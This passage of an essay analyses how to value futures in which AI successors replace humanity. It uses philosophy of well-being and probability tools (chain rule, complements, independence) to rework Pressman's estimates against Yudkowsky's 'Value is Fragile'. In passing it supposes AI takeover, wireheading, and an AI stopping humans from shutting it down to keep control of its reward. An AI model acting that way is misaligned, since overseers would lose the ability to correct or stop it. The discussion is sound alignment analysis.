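A related debate is about what makes a single life go well. Some philosophers defend a **hybrid theory**, on which the main good is a combination, such as enjoying something that is worth enjoying. They do so in response to two conclusions that many philosophers find hard to accept. A life of eating chocolate and rolling in mud could be ideal if only pleasure counts, and so could a life without any enjoyment if only things like knowledge and achievement count.

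*On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) discusses several hybrid theories. Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty might have "little or no value" without pleasure, and that pleasure in many other things might also have none. Susan Wolf holds that a life has meaning when the person actively engages in projects of real worth. Kagan holds that well-being consists in enjoying objective goods.

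Hurka calls a hybrid theory radical if neither element has any value without the other, and moderate if each has some value alone and the combination has more. Only the radical version has the same structure as the conjunctive rule. Wolf's theory is moderate, and Parfit's phrase "little or no value" fits either version. A theory can also be lopsided, with only one element having value alone. John Stuart Mill's view of higher pleasures may be an example, since he thinks simple pleasures have some value but reading poetry without pleasure has none.

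Under these theories, many lists of conditions have a weakness in that the listed components can all be present without being combined in the right way. Suppose someone reads poetry without enjoying it while enjoying a piece of chocolate. Pleasure and poetry are both present, but Hurka points out that hybrid theorists want the person to take pleasure *in the poetry*.

A future could pass Pressman's tests in an equally unsatisfying way. Conscious beings might live in dull comfort while unconscious machines do all the learning, and this future would have both consciousness and active learning if the two are checked separately. Pressman's original phrase, about conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun, avoids this problem because the same beings must meet every condition. That requirement is easy to lose when the phrase becomes a list, and futures that nobody meant to count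 as good may then pass.

Hurka's main criticism is that each element of a hybrid theory has considerable value on its own. He borrows one case from the philosopher Alexander Sarch, who imagines a person who can't feel pleasure or pain but still achieves many remarkable things. This life seems better than one in which the same person watches paint dry. In Hurka's own, more realistic case, Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money and would just as happily earn it by counting blades of grass. He enjoys the sunshine, his family and much else, but not the golf. A radical hybrid theory implies that his life is no better than it would be if he counted grass for the same pay, which Hurka finds hard to believe.

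Hurka tests the other element with the case of Aristotle, who may have taken pleasure in what he wrongly believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. Aristotle lacked this knowledge, but his pleasure was still a fitting response to knowledge, and Hurka thinks it had significant worth. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's deluded mind would keep something of value. A mind that is delighted because it believes it has helped a friend at least cares about helping friends.

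For readers who share Hurka's intuitions, these cases are good evidence that a missing component doesn't reduce the value to zero. They are weaker evidence that combining components adds no extra value. If a joyless scientist's life is worse than a joyful one's, the missing joy might explain the whole difference, or the missing combination might explain part of it. Hurka says it is hard to tell which, and he allows that some hybrid theory may be true.

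The debate also has limited relevance to whole futures. Every person in Hurka's examples is conscious, so the examples don't test whether consciousness is necessary. And a theory of well-being concerns what is good *for someone*. Kagan accepts that knowledge nobody enjoys can make a person's life better without making the person better off. So a reader could accept even a radical hybrid theory of well-being and still think that an unenjoyed discovery adds value to a future.

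### Can value always be a sum?

Some philosophers argue that value is additive and that apparent exceptions come from listing the wrong things. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz gives the example of liking bike rides and liking music but disliking the two together, because Schwarz also cares about being able to focus. Once focus is on the list, the values can add up again. Schwarz gives the same kind of explanation for Immanuel Kant's supposed view that happiness is good for virtuous people but not for vicious ones, where the missing item is getting what one deserves.

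Schwarz acknowledges that this approach can handle any pattern of values. In the worst case, the list has a single item that describes the future completely. Someone with conjunctive values can therefore call them additive by listing one item, "all six conditions hold", and giving it a value of 1. So additivity in this sense doesn't count against Yudkowsky. Schwarz presents it as a constraint on how we organize our thinking about value, not as a discovery about which things are valuable.

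Expanding the list of conditions until their values add up doesn't make the probabilities any easier to estimate either. The rule that gave 0.2 each to consciousness and variety, and another 0.6 to having both, is already a sum of three items. But the third item's probability is the joint probability that a future is both conscious and varied. The expansion moves the dependence between conditions from the value function into the items.

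The approach is still useful for writing the list. Schwarz's underlying requirement is separability, which means that replacing one component with another always changes the total in the same direction. If variety improves conscious futures but makes no difference to unconscious ones, the list doesn't meet this requirement. The natural fix is then to replace "variety" with "varied experience", which may be closer to what the person cared about.

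Even separability isn't quite enough to guarantee that a future's value is the sum of its components' values. One further assumption is roughly that adjusting a single component can produce any overall value between those produced by two of its alternatives. A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that this might fail if the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, because the possible values may then form two groups with a gap between them. Yes-or-no conditions always leave gaps, since they have no state between holding and failing.

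Wedgwood, in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, reaches a weighted sum from assumptions that are easier to dispute. He starts from choices in which different values favor different options, such as one restaurant with better food and another with lower prices. He assumes that each value can rank uncertain prospects by something like expected utility, using the same probabilities. He also assumes two principles:

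- if every value favors two options equally, the options are equally good overall;
- if every value favors one option at least as much as another, and some value favors it more, it is better overall.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining people's preferences then implies that overall value is a weighted sum.

In the earlier choice between two coin flips, "both or neither" and "exactly one", each condition has a 50% chance under either flip. If consciousness and variety are the only two values, and each depends only on its own condition, then the flips are equally good for each value. By the first principle, they are equally good overall. Anyone who prefers "both or neither" must reject that principle or count the combination as a further value.

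The second principle rules out the conjunctive rule more directly. If variety is a value in its own right, adding it to an unconscious universe must be an improvement. Someone who sees no improvement can reply that variety isn't a value in that universe. Wedgwood's view permits this reply, because he lets both the list of relevant values and their weights depend on the whole situation. His theorem allows the weights to change from one choice to the next, so it doesn't show that consciousness and variety have fixed weights across all possible futures.

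In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling identifies a limit of fixed weights. In the model, an act depends on two factors, each of which adds its weight to the case for acting if it is present and subtracts the same weight if it is absent. A person ought to act if the total passes zero. With only one factor present, the total is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁. These are opposites, so they can lead to the same verdict only if both are zero. The model therefore can't represent both acts for which either factor is enough and acts that require both, because the first kind needs a total of zero to count as a yes and the second needs it to count as a no.

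Keeling's result applies to yes-or-no verdicts with a cut-off at zero, and a rule with a movable cut-off, such as "at least k of n", avoids it. But a list of conditions is likely to contain some that are all necessary and others that can substitute for each other, and a single rule with fixed weights for the whole list will probably misrepresent one of these groups.

### A worthless outcome and a slightly wrong goal

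Yudkowsky's essay opens with a separate prediction, that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morality. People often discuss both claims under the same name, but this one is about how goals lead to outcomes, while the claim about single blows is about how good those outcomes are.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose value is conjunctive, but an AI's goals differ from ours only in that it likes music slightly more and sport slightly less. All the necessary components survive, so little value is lost. Now suppose value is additive, so that no component depends on any other, but an AI counts convincing imitations of people as people. If imitations took slightly less energy to run, the AI might fill the universe with them, and almost all value would be lost.

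Yudkowsky bases the prediction on the idea that valuable things exist because something works to create them. A good civilization takes matter and energy, and an AI that doesn't care about it will have other uses for both. One objection is that any intelligent mind would develop boredom, since exploring new options is useful. He answers that most goal-driven minds would explore only as long as it helped them reach their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. He attributes the human taste for novelty for its own sake to our particular evolution.

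An agent could have a way to break out of loops and still settle into endless repetition once it had what it wanted. That is a reason to lower Pressman's 0.9 for boredom, but not a reason to think that a repetitive future would be worthless.

Critics have questioned the prediction because an AI that learns values from human behavior and writing might get many details wrong without leaving out anything essential. Yudkowsky's examples resemble the mistakes of someone who lists human values by hand and forgets one, such as consciousness, much as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. A system that learns from many pictures of faces may instead form an idea of a face that is slightly off but still recognizable.

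That is plausible for ordinary cases, but a powerful AI may look for extreme ones. An image-recognition network can classify ordinary photographs well, yet when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of it, they often get a noisy pattern that looks like nothing in particular. Whether learned values have the same problem is an empirical question that neither the comparison with faces nor the noisy images can settle.

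The outcome also depends on what happens after the error. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people may be able to correct them faster than the errors accumulate. Laws and social pressure already correct companies and governments whose goals differ from the public's, though imperfectly. If one system takes control suddenly, its first mistakes may be permanent. An AI that asks for permission before doing anything irreversible is safer than one that doesn't, even if their goals contain the same mistake.

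The claim that a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless outcome is about how sensitive the outcome's value is to changes in the goal. It is incomplete until someone specifies what changes, by how much, and what process turns the goal into an outcome. Two people who agree about human values may still disagree about whether value is fragile because they have different processes in mind.

"By how much" has a precise version. Let u(x) be the true value of future x, and let g(x) be the value that an AI's goal gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than e. If the AI chooses the future a, which scores highest on g, while b is truly the best, then

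u(a) ≥ g(a) − e ≥ g(b) − e ≥ u(b) − 2e.

The middle step holds because a has the highest score. If the goal's score is always within 0.02 of the true value, the AI loses at most 0.04 in value, however hard it optimizes and whichever rule describes the true value.

The condition "always" is demanding because a small average error is not enough. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, the best of which is worth 1. An AI's goal leads it to score 999 of them correctly but to give 1.1 to the last one, which is worthless. The average error is only 0.0011, yet if the AI picks the future with the highest score, it will pick the worthless one. A random choice would almost always avoid it. Testing a goal on typical cases can therefore miss the errors that do the most harm under strong optimization.

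How bad it is to leave a component out of an AI's goal depends on how much value a future loses without that component. Suppose a goal ignores boredom but is otherwise perfect. Under the conjunctive rule, it assigns a value of 1 to an endless replay of one experience that is really worth 0, which is the largest possible error. Under the additive rule with six equal shares, it overrates the replay by only a sixth, and an AI that pursues it can lose no more than a sixth of the value.

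### Sorting the conditions

A reader who wants to build a value function can sort the conditions into three groups. A **necessary** condition is one without which a future is worth almost nothing. A **contributing** condition adds value, but much remains without it. A **replaceable** condition matters little as long as some other condition holds. These questions help to sort them:

1. Would a future without the condition be worse even if everything else went equally well? If not, the condition is only a means, and it belongs in the probability estimates.
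2. Do the same beings have to meet this condition and another one? If so, combine them, as in "varied experience".
3. If only this condition fails, how does the future compare with the complete one, and with an empty universe? A future can be far better than an empty universe and still keep only a small share of the full value.
4. Does losing the condition cost much more when a particular other condition has failed too? If so, the two may be replacements for each other.
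5. How much does the condition add to futures that lack several others? A condition that adds a lot to a complete future may add nothing to a poor one.
6. Could a future ever be better without it? If so, none of the three labels is enough, and the value function needs negative values.

Here is one way to sort Pressman's six conditions. Other people will reasonably disagree with it.

| Conditions | Group | Value if they fail |
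|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Necessary | 0 |
| Avoiding wireheading | Necessary | 0 |
| Boredom and active learning | Replaceable, since either prevents endless repetition | 0 only if both fail |
| More than one mind, and care for each other | Contributing, as a pair | Half the value remains if either fails |

If all six estimates are independent, the probability that at least one of boredom and active learning holds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, while the probability of company with mutual care is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The expected value is

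0.8 × 0.8 × 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.891),

or about 0.60, compared with 0.46 when every condition is necessary. A reader who agrees with Hurka about Aristotle might move wireheading to the contributing group. If wireheading also leaves half the value, the result rises to 0.67.

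## Conditional probabilities, and the chances of losing all, some or none

The 0.60 and 0.67 in the last example depend on the assumption that the six conditions are independent. We can calculate the chance that all six hold without that assumption, by multiplying probabilities that are each conditional on all the earlier conditions holding. The product is then exact, however closely the conditions are related.

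### The chain rule

Yan and Cain (2020), in *Conditional Probability*, a set of lecture notes for computer science students, give the general rule for n events:

P(E₁ and … and Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁ and E₂) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁ and … and Eₙ₋₁)

This is the **chain rule**. In the invented table of 100 futures, 80 contain conscious beings, and 76 of those are also varied. Suppose that 57 of the 76 contain more than one mind as well. The chain rule gives

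80/100 × 76/80 × 57/76 = 57/100.

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product must match the count. It doesn't matter how many of the other 24 futures contain more than one mind, because they have already been excluded. If the conditions are independent, marginal probabilities can replace the conditional ones.

The conditions can come in any order without changing the answer, but some orders are easier to think about. Yan (2019) gives students the example of a Halloween party that is awesome only if there is candy, there is music, you wear a costume and nobody else wears the same one. Students can start with any of the four, though it is hard to say how likely someone is to wear the same costume as you before you know whether you are wearing one.

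The chain rule also needs only six estimates to give the chance that all six conditions hold, rather than the 63 needed to give the probability of every combination, because nobody has to estimate what happens after a condition fails. Other probabilities, such as the chance that all six fail, do require those estimates.

### Pressman's estimates as a chain

Pressman multiplies by the probability of caring, 0.99, before the three conditions for fun. Because the 0.99 is conditional on the successors wanting fun, it makes more sense at the end of the chain.

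| Factor | Estimate | What the chain rule requires it to assume | What Pressman's argument assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 0.80 | Nothing | Nothing about the other five |
| More than one mind | 0.90 | Consciousness | Nothing about the other five |
| Get bored | 0.90 | The two above | The successors are working agents |
| Avoid wireheading | 0.80 | The three above | Developers have built general-purpose AI |
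| Active learning | 0.90 | The four above | Future agents resemble successful current ones |
| Care about each other | 0.99 | All five above | The successors want to have fun |

Only the 0.99 is close to the kind of conditional probability the chain rule requires. The other estimates are right for the chain if adding the missing assumptions wouldn't change them. That is plausible for some pairs, since the number of minds has no obvious effect on whether they get bored.

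Independence is much less plausible for boredom and active learning. Besides breaking loops, boredom could be a drive to explore more when learning slows down, as Pressman suggests in *Varieties of Doom*. An agent with that drive is already doing something very close to active learning, so the probability of active learning given boredom would be nearly 1. Multiplying by 0.9 again would then count the same risk twice. Using 1 instead raises the product from 0.46 to 0.51. If boredom only breaks loops, an agent could satisfy it by rotating among familiar activities without learning anything, and 0.9 remains reasonable.

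Replacing a conditional estimate with a marginal one can also cause double counting. Nobody can care about other minds if there are none, so the marginal probability of caring is at most 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. A careful forecaster might enter this more cautious-looking figure in the list and still multiply by 0.9 for the existence of other minds. The product would then wrongly fall to 0.42, because the forecaster would have counted the risk of a solitary mind twice.

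### Keeping the background the same

All six of Pressman's questions are about AI successors, so every estimate should also be conditional on AI having replaced humanity. Yan and Cain point out that the usual rules still hold if the same condition is added to every probability.

Pressman's 0.8 estimate for wireheading is explicitly conditional on a slightly different event, seeing general-purpose AI. But most general-purpose AI might never replace anyone, and the systems that do could be unusual.

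Suppose developers build general-purpose AI in 100 possible futures, and it avoids wireheading in 80 of them. Suppose also that AI replaces humanity in 4 of those 80 futures and in 6 of the other 20. These numbers are invented, but the total of 10 matches the 10% risk in Pressman's choice between buttons. The AI avoids wireheading in only 4 of the 10 futures where it replaces humanity, so the right factor is 0.4, and the product for all six conditions falls to 0.23.

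Pressman's discussion gives some reason to expect a shift in this direction. An AI that has seized control of its reward counter still has a reason to stop humans from shutting it down, since it wants to keep that control. Pressman also describes a worst case in which the problem first appears after the AI is superintelligent. But an AI with goals in the outside world may have more uses for the whole planet than one that only wants to protect a counter. The shift could therefore go either way, and 0.8 doesn't reflect it.

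The estimates should refer to the same time, too. One commenter on the essay thought that 0.8 for consciousness might be right at the start of an AI takeover, but that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would later get rid of it. Another replied that this might be impossible, because intelligence requires awareness and experience may not be separable from it. The chain rule can accommodate the disagreement by splitting consciousness into two factors:

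P(conscious in the long run) = P(conscious at first) × P(still conscious later | conscious at first)

Someone who gives the second factor 0.75 would lower the 0.8 to 0.6. This leaves out the possibility that unconscious successors become conscious later. *Losing the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly says that the main reason to expect any lasting feature of minds in the distant future is that something wants it there. One set of goals could therefore preserve or remove several conditions together.

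### The probability of losing everything

After finding the chance that all six conditions hold, Pressman subtracts each estimate from 1 and multiplies the results:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

Pressman gives this figure, 4 in 10 million, as the probability of the classic paperclip scenario, in which nothing of value remains. Pressman had previously told people it was below 1%, and found the new number consistent with that, if "a little extreme".

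If the six conditions are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 4 in 10 million. A commenter objected that anyone who accepts *Value is Fragile* should instead use the chance that at least one fails, because on that view losing any one condition destroys nearly all the value. The probability of a nearly worthless future is then 1 − 0.4619 = 0.5381, which is more than a million times larger. The commenter didn't personally accept this view.

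Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe a computer network path that passes through n routers, each of which may fail independently. A message gets through only if no router fails, so the path works with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that router i fails. If six routers had failure probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the connection would be down 54% of the time. Multiplying the failure probabilities would wrongly suggest that it was almost never down. That calculation would be correct for six backup routers, any one of which could carry the message alone.

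The value function determines whether the conditions are more like routers in a row, where one failure is enough to lose everything, or like backups, where everything is lost only if all of them fail. The table gives the probability of a future with no value under several value functions, using the original six estimates and assuming the conditions are independent.

| Rule | Futures with no value | Probability |
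|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal shares | Those that lack all six conditions | 0.0000004 |
| Consciousness necessary, other five averaged | Those without consciousness, or with nothing else | 0.20 |
| Consciousness, boredom and avoiding wireheading each necessary, the rest optional | Those that lack any of these three | 0.42 |
| Conjunctive | Those that lack any of the six | 0.54 |

Pressman's figure therefore suits someone with additive values. Another commenter noticed that Pressman seemed to give each property a fraction of the value, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to require all of them at once for any significant value. But Pressman multiplies the six original estimates to get the chance that we would recognize the successors as valuable, which treats every condition as a requirement. The two products leave a probability of almost 0.54 that the successors meet some of the conditions but not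 all. The essay doesn't value these futures separately.

Another problem with using the figure as an estimate of the paperclip scenario is that the paperclip maximizer doesn't have to fail all six tests. A different commenter pointed out that it could be self-aware, consist of many coordinated parts, break out of loops and keep learning, all to make more paperclips. It would also pass Pressman's test for wireheading in the narrow sense, because the AI in the usual example fills the universe with real paperclips, which it would have no need to do if it tampered with its own count.

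So the product includes a factor of 0.2 for an event that doesn't happen in the classic story. The probability of that story depends mainly on how likely an AI is to have such a goal, and none of the six estimates measures this directly. Someone who thinks a universe of conscious, curious paperclip makers is worthless should add a condition to the list, perhaps that the successors pursue something worth pursuing.

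### Complements of conditional probabilities

4 in 10 million is too low even as an estimate of the chance that all six conditions fail. The 0.01 in the product is one minus 0.99, the probability that the successors care about each other given that they want to have fun. Pressman's argument also assumes that they have company, so the 0.01 is the chance that beings who want fun and have company don't care about each other. If every condition fails, there is only one mind, with nobody to care about, so the correct factor is 1, as a commenter pointed out.

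The general rule is

P(not A | B) = 1 − P(A | B).

The condition B stays the same on both sides. The probability of "not A" given "not B" is a separate quantity, and P(A | B) doesn't determine it. In the original table of 100 futures, 76 of the 80 conscious futures are varied, so the chance of repetition given consciousness is 4/80, or 0.05. The chance of repetition without consciousness is 6/20, or 0.30. Someone who wants the probability that both conditions fail needs the 0.30:

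0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

This matches the six futures in the table. Using the 0.05 would give 0.01, a sixth of the right answer.

The same calculation for company and caring shows the source of the error. The third column treats 0.9 and 0.99 as independent marginal probabilities, while the last column uses 0.99 only when there is company.

| More than one mind | They care about each other | As if independent | Caring requires company |
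|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Yes | No | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| No | Yes | 0.099 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.001 | 0.100 |

Treating the two as independent puts almost 10% of the probability on a solitary mind that cares about the others. Moving that probability to the last row makes the joint failure a hundred times more likely. The product for losing everything becomes

0.2 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00004,

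or 4 in 100,000. The 0.4619 doesn't change, because the first row of the table is the same under both assumptions.

Multiplying complements is legitimate when the conditions really are independent. Yan and Cain (2020) show in their slides on independence that if E is independent of F, it is also independent of "not F". The reason is short:

P(E and not F) = P(E) − P(E) × P(F) = P(E) × (1 − P(F))

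Applying the same step to E shows that "not E" and "not F" are also independent. Caring and company can't be independent, since one is impossible without the other.

Boredom and active learning may not be independent either. If one mechanism produces both, an agent that doesn't get bored doesn't keep learning, and the final 0.1 should also be 1. That raises the probability of losing everything by another factor of ten, to 4 in 10,000. It also raises the chance that all six hold, but only by about a ninth, from 0.46 to 0.51.

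Both corrections together leave the chance that all six conditions fail well under 1%. But they make it a thousand times larger than the original figure, and other links between the conditions could raise it further. The chain rule for total failure is

P(none hold) = P(not E₁) × P(not E₂ | not E₁) × … × P(not Eₙ | none of the others hold).

Every factor after the first is the chance of a further failure, given the earlier ones. An example is the chance that an AI wireheads, given that it is a single, unconscious mind that never gets bored. Pressman's arguments don't address such cases, and most people who make a list like this wouldn't think to ask about them. Good estimates of the chance that everything holds can therefore be nearly useless for estimating the chance that everything fails.

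### How many conditions fail

Between keeping everything and losing everything are the mixed futures. A convenient way to summarize them is by the number of conditions they lack.

When the conditions are independent and have different probabilities, this number follows what statisticians call the **Poisson binomial distribution**. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, trace it to the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who extended the ordinary model of repeated trials to trials with unequal chances of success. It is used in finance and in studies of equipment reliability. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) uses it to describe how many of the patients still being followed in a medical trial will have a relapse or other event within a given time, when each patient has a different risk.

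Adding up combinations, as in the earlier calculation for exactly five of six, becomes slow for long lists because each extra condition doubles their number. *Uncertain Spatial Data Management* (2020) covers a faster method that adds one condition at a time. If the new condition holds with probability p, then

new P(k lost) = old P(k lost) × p + old P(k − 1 lost) × (1 − p).

After we add a new condition, exactly k have failed only if k had already failed and the new one holds, or k − 1 had failed and the new one fails too. Pressman's estimates, starting with consciousness, give these results.

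| After adding | None lost | Exactly one lost | Two or more lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| More than one mind | 0.720 | 0.260 | 0.020 |
| Care about each other | 0.713 | 0.265 | 0.023 |
| Get bored | 0.642 | 0.309 | 0.049 |
| Avoid wireheading | 0.513 | 0.376 | 0.111 |
| Active learning | 0.462 | 0.390 | 0.149 |

For example, the 0.260 in the second row is the chance that consciousness fails and there is more than one mind (0.2 × 0.9), plus the chance that consciousness doesn't fail and there is not more than one mind (0.8 × 0.1).

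The last row is the distribution for the full list. Of the futures that lose any conditions, 72% lose exactly one. This is because all the estimates are fairly high, so losing two requires two unlikely events.

A quick way to check the second column is the formula

P(exactly one lost) / P(none lost) = (1 − p₁)/p₁ + … + (1 − pₙ)/pₙ.

Each term is the odds that one condition fails. For Pressman's list, the terms sum to 0.84, and 0.84 × 0.462 is about 0.39. Consciousness and avoiding wireheading contribute 0.25 each, and the next largest terms are 0.11.

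These figures still give some probability to an impossible case, a solitary mind that cares about others. Correcting for this moves some futures from one loss to two, because a future without company also lacks mutual care. A more extreme reading of Pressman's 0.99 is that successors care about each other only if they also meet all three conditions for fun. The table compares the possibilities.

| Conditions lost | Independent | Caring requires company | Caring requires company and all three conditions for fun |
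|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| One | 0.390 | 0.338 | 0.120 |
| Two | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.273 |
| Three or more | 0.022 | 0.059 | 0.145 |

With only the correction for company, futures that lack exactly one condition still make up 63% of those that lack any, compared with 22% in the last column. The extreme reading goes further than Pressman does, since people can care about each other without enjoying games or novelty. But it shows that the number of losses depends partly on how someone divides the list. In most of the futures that move from one loss to two, a single failure has also eliminated mutual care. The additional loss matters if it makes those futures much worse, but counting it separately exaggerates the damage if someone included care mainly as a sign that the successors were having fun together.

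### What a future with one loss is worth

Under independence, the expected value is

0.462 × 1 + 0.390 × v + 0.149 × w,

where v is the average value of futures that lack exactly one condition and w is the average for those that lack more. The table shows what happens as v rises from nothing to almost full value. One column sets w to zero, while the other makes further losses harmless, so that w equals v.

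| Average value with one loss (v) | Expected value if w = 0 | Expected value if w = v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Raising v from 0 to 0.95 adds 0.37 even if every future with more losses is worthless. Raising w can then add at most 0.14.

The table also helps in judging the earlier guess that failures keep 0.2 of their value on average, which was used to calculate that AI successors would have about 0.37 of the value of a human-made future. Since 72% of the failures lack only one condition, an average of 0.2 means that these futures are worth about 0.28 if all the other failures are worth nothing. A reader who thinks that a happy, conscious civilization without active learning keeps most of its value will probably find 0.28 too low. One commenter, in contrast, thought Pressman's 70% for a successor civilization was at least ten times too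 high, because human values contain something like "a lot of min operators". A minimum gives a future the score of its worst condition, which for yes-or-no conditions is the same as the conjunctive rule with v equal to 0.

An average can also hide large differences between the conditions. The probability that consciousness is the only condition to fail is 0.115, and it is the same for avoiding wireheading. Together these two kinds of future make up 59% of the futures with one loss. If they are worth nothing and the other four kinds are worth 0.95 each, the expected value is 0.61, much closer to the conjunctive result than to the 0.83 in the table. Whether a wireheaded civilization has any value therefore affects the answer more than whether a solitary one does.

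Negative values matter when they are large or when the future is likely. The clearest candidate for a negative value on Pressman's list is a civilization of conscious beings who want fun, have company and don't care about each other, since some of them might enjoy cruelty. With every other condition in place, its probability is about 0.005, so valuing it at −1 instead of 0 would lower the expected value by 0.005. A reader who thinks such a future could be a hundred times as bad as a good future is good would have to subtract 0.47, enough to cancel all the value of the futures in which every condition holds.

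### How to write out the mixed futures

A probability tree organizes the conditions and their complements. Each condition is a fork, with one branch where it holds and another where it fails.

1. Put each condition after the ones it depends on. Company comes before caring, for example.
2. At each fork, estimate the probability that the condition holds given everything earlier on that branch, including the failures. The other branch gets the complement of that estimate.
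3. Remove the impossible branches. Caring without company accounts for 16 of the 64 combinations on Pressman's list, which leaves 48.
4. Multiply along each branch. The results should sum to 1. Adding the branches on which a particular condition holds gives its marginal probability, and if that number looks wrong, at least one of the estimates needs another look.
5. Sort the futures by probability, then describe the likeliest ones in a sentence each and give each a value. It is easier to judge a described civilization than a row of yeses and noes.
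6. Value the remaining futures as a group, once pessimistically and once optimistically. If the difference wouldn't change the decision, stop there.

Here is the result for Pressman's estimates if caring requires company and the conditions are otherwise independent. The values come from the earlier sorting of the conditions as necessary, replaceable or contributing.

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution |
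|---|---|---|---|
| All six conditions hold | 0.462 | 1 | 0.462 |
| Inventive, cooperative machines with no experiences | 0.115 | 0 | 0 |
| Conscious beings who have wireheaded | 0.115 | 0 | 0 |
| One conscious mind, with nobody to care about | 0.052 | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| A civilization that keeps learning but never gets bored | 0.051 | 1 | 0.051 |
| A civilization that gets bored but has stopped learning | 0.051 | 1 | 0.051 |
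| The other 42 combinations | 0.153 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.076 |

The six futures with their own rows contribute 0.59 to the expected value. Each of the other 42 is worth at most 0.5 under this sorting, so the total is between 0.59 and 0.67. Valuing those 42 separately gives the same total as before, 0.60. They add only 0.009 because nearly nine tenths of their probability belongs to futures without consciousness, with wireheading, or with neither boredom nor learning.

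## Checking independence, and what dependence does to the result

The total of 0.60 assumes that company and mutual care are the only linked conditions. In *Varieties of Doom*, Pressman describes the seven kinds of doom as interlocking and "not mutually independent", but multiplies the probabilities of the six conditions of a good future without asking whether those conditions are linked too. One commenter thought independence was unlikely, but probably a fine assumption for such a rough estimate. That is about right for the 0.46 chance that all six conditions hold, but a modest link between them can make the chance that all six fail thousands of times higher.

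### What independence requires

Two conditions are independent if the probability that both hold equals the product of their marginal probabilities. With three or more conditions, checking every pair isn't enough. The standard example comes from the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, and *A Course on Elementary Probability Theory* (2017) presents it with four cards, numbered 112, 121, 211 and 222. Someone draws a card at random, and the three events are that the first digit is a 1, that the second is a 1, and that the third is a 1.

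Each event happens on two of the four cards, so its probability is 1/2. Any two of them happen together on exactly one card, so their joint probability is 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. Every pair is therefore independent. But no card has three 1s, so the probability of all three events is zero, while multiplying their probabilities gives 1/8. Multiplying also gives 1/8 for the probability that none of the events happens, but the correct value is 1/4, because one of the four cards, 222, has no 1s.

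*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version in which the error is in the opposite direction. A four-sided die has a red face, a blue face, a green face and a face with all three colors. Each color appears with probability 1/2 and each pair of colors with probability 1/4, as before. This time all three appear together with probability 1/4, and at least one always appears.

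**Mutual independence** rules out both cases. It requires the joint probability of every group of two or more conditions to equal the product of their marginal probabilities. Six conditions form 57 such groups, only 15 of which are pairs.

Checking only the largest group isn't enough either, because multiplying can give the right probability that every condition holds and the wrong probability that every condition fails. In the original table of 100 futures, 76 are conscious and varied, 18 are only one of these, and 6 are neither. Suppose a third condition holds in 36 of the 76, 12 of the 18 and 2 of the 6, for a total of 50. All three conditions then hold in 36 futures, which matches the product, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. But all three fail in four futures, while the product of the complements, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, predicts one.

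Independence can also be an accident of the numbers. *Independent Events in a Simple Random Experiment and the Meaning of Independence* (2012) explains that when someone tosses a coin and rolls a die, arbitrarily small changes to the probabilities of the individual outcomes can leave no independent events. Bending the coin or loading the die, however, leaves about a hundred events independent, because the coin still has no effect on the die. The independence between pairs of Bernstein's events is the kind that small changes to the probabilities can destroy.

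Nobody knows the probabilities of distant futures precisely enough to establish from the numbers alone that two conditions are independent. A good reason to treat them as independent has to be about their causes, as it is for a coin toss and a die roll.

### A test for dependence

Nobody can check 57 equations about the far future, but in practice you can ask whether learning that one condition failed would change your estimate for another.

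If you learn only that AI successors are not conscious, and your probability that they avoid wireheading stays at 0.8, you are treating consciousness and wireheading as independent. Pressman's arguments are a reason to lower that probability. Pressman thinks an AI is less likely to be conscious the more it relies on tree search. A good enough search also tends to find the easiest way to raise its own reward, which is to tamper with the measurement. Learning that successors are not conscious therefore makes it more likely that they rely on search, and so that they wirehead.

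Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let 25% of successors rely heavily on search. Among these, consciousness and avoiding wireheading each have a probability of 0.5, and among the rest each has 0.9. The marginal probabilities are the same as Pressman's:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8.

If the successors are unconscious, the probability that they rely on search rises from 0.25 to 0.625, and the probability that they avoid wireheading falls from 0.80 to 0.65. The probability that they are conscious and avoid wireheading is then 0.67, compared with 0.64 under independence. The probability that they are unconscious and wirehead is 0.07, compared with 0.04. Replacing 0.64 with 0.67 in Pressman's product raises it from 0.46 to 0.48.

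Asking about failures is better than asking about successes because learning that a likely condition holds changes the other probabilities only a little. For example, learning that the successors are conscious would raise the probability that they avoid wireheading only from 0.80 to 0.84.

The question should also cover several failures at once. With Bernstein's cards, learning that the first digit is not a 1 doesn't change the probability that the second is a 1, but once you know two digits, you know the third. For Pressman's list, a reader might imagine successors that never get bored, don't learn and have no company, and then ask whether 0.8 is still a sensible estimate for consciousness.

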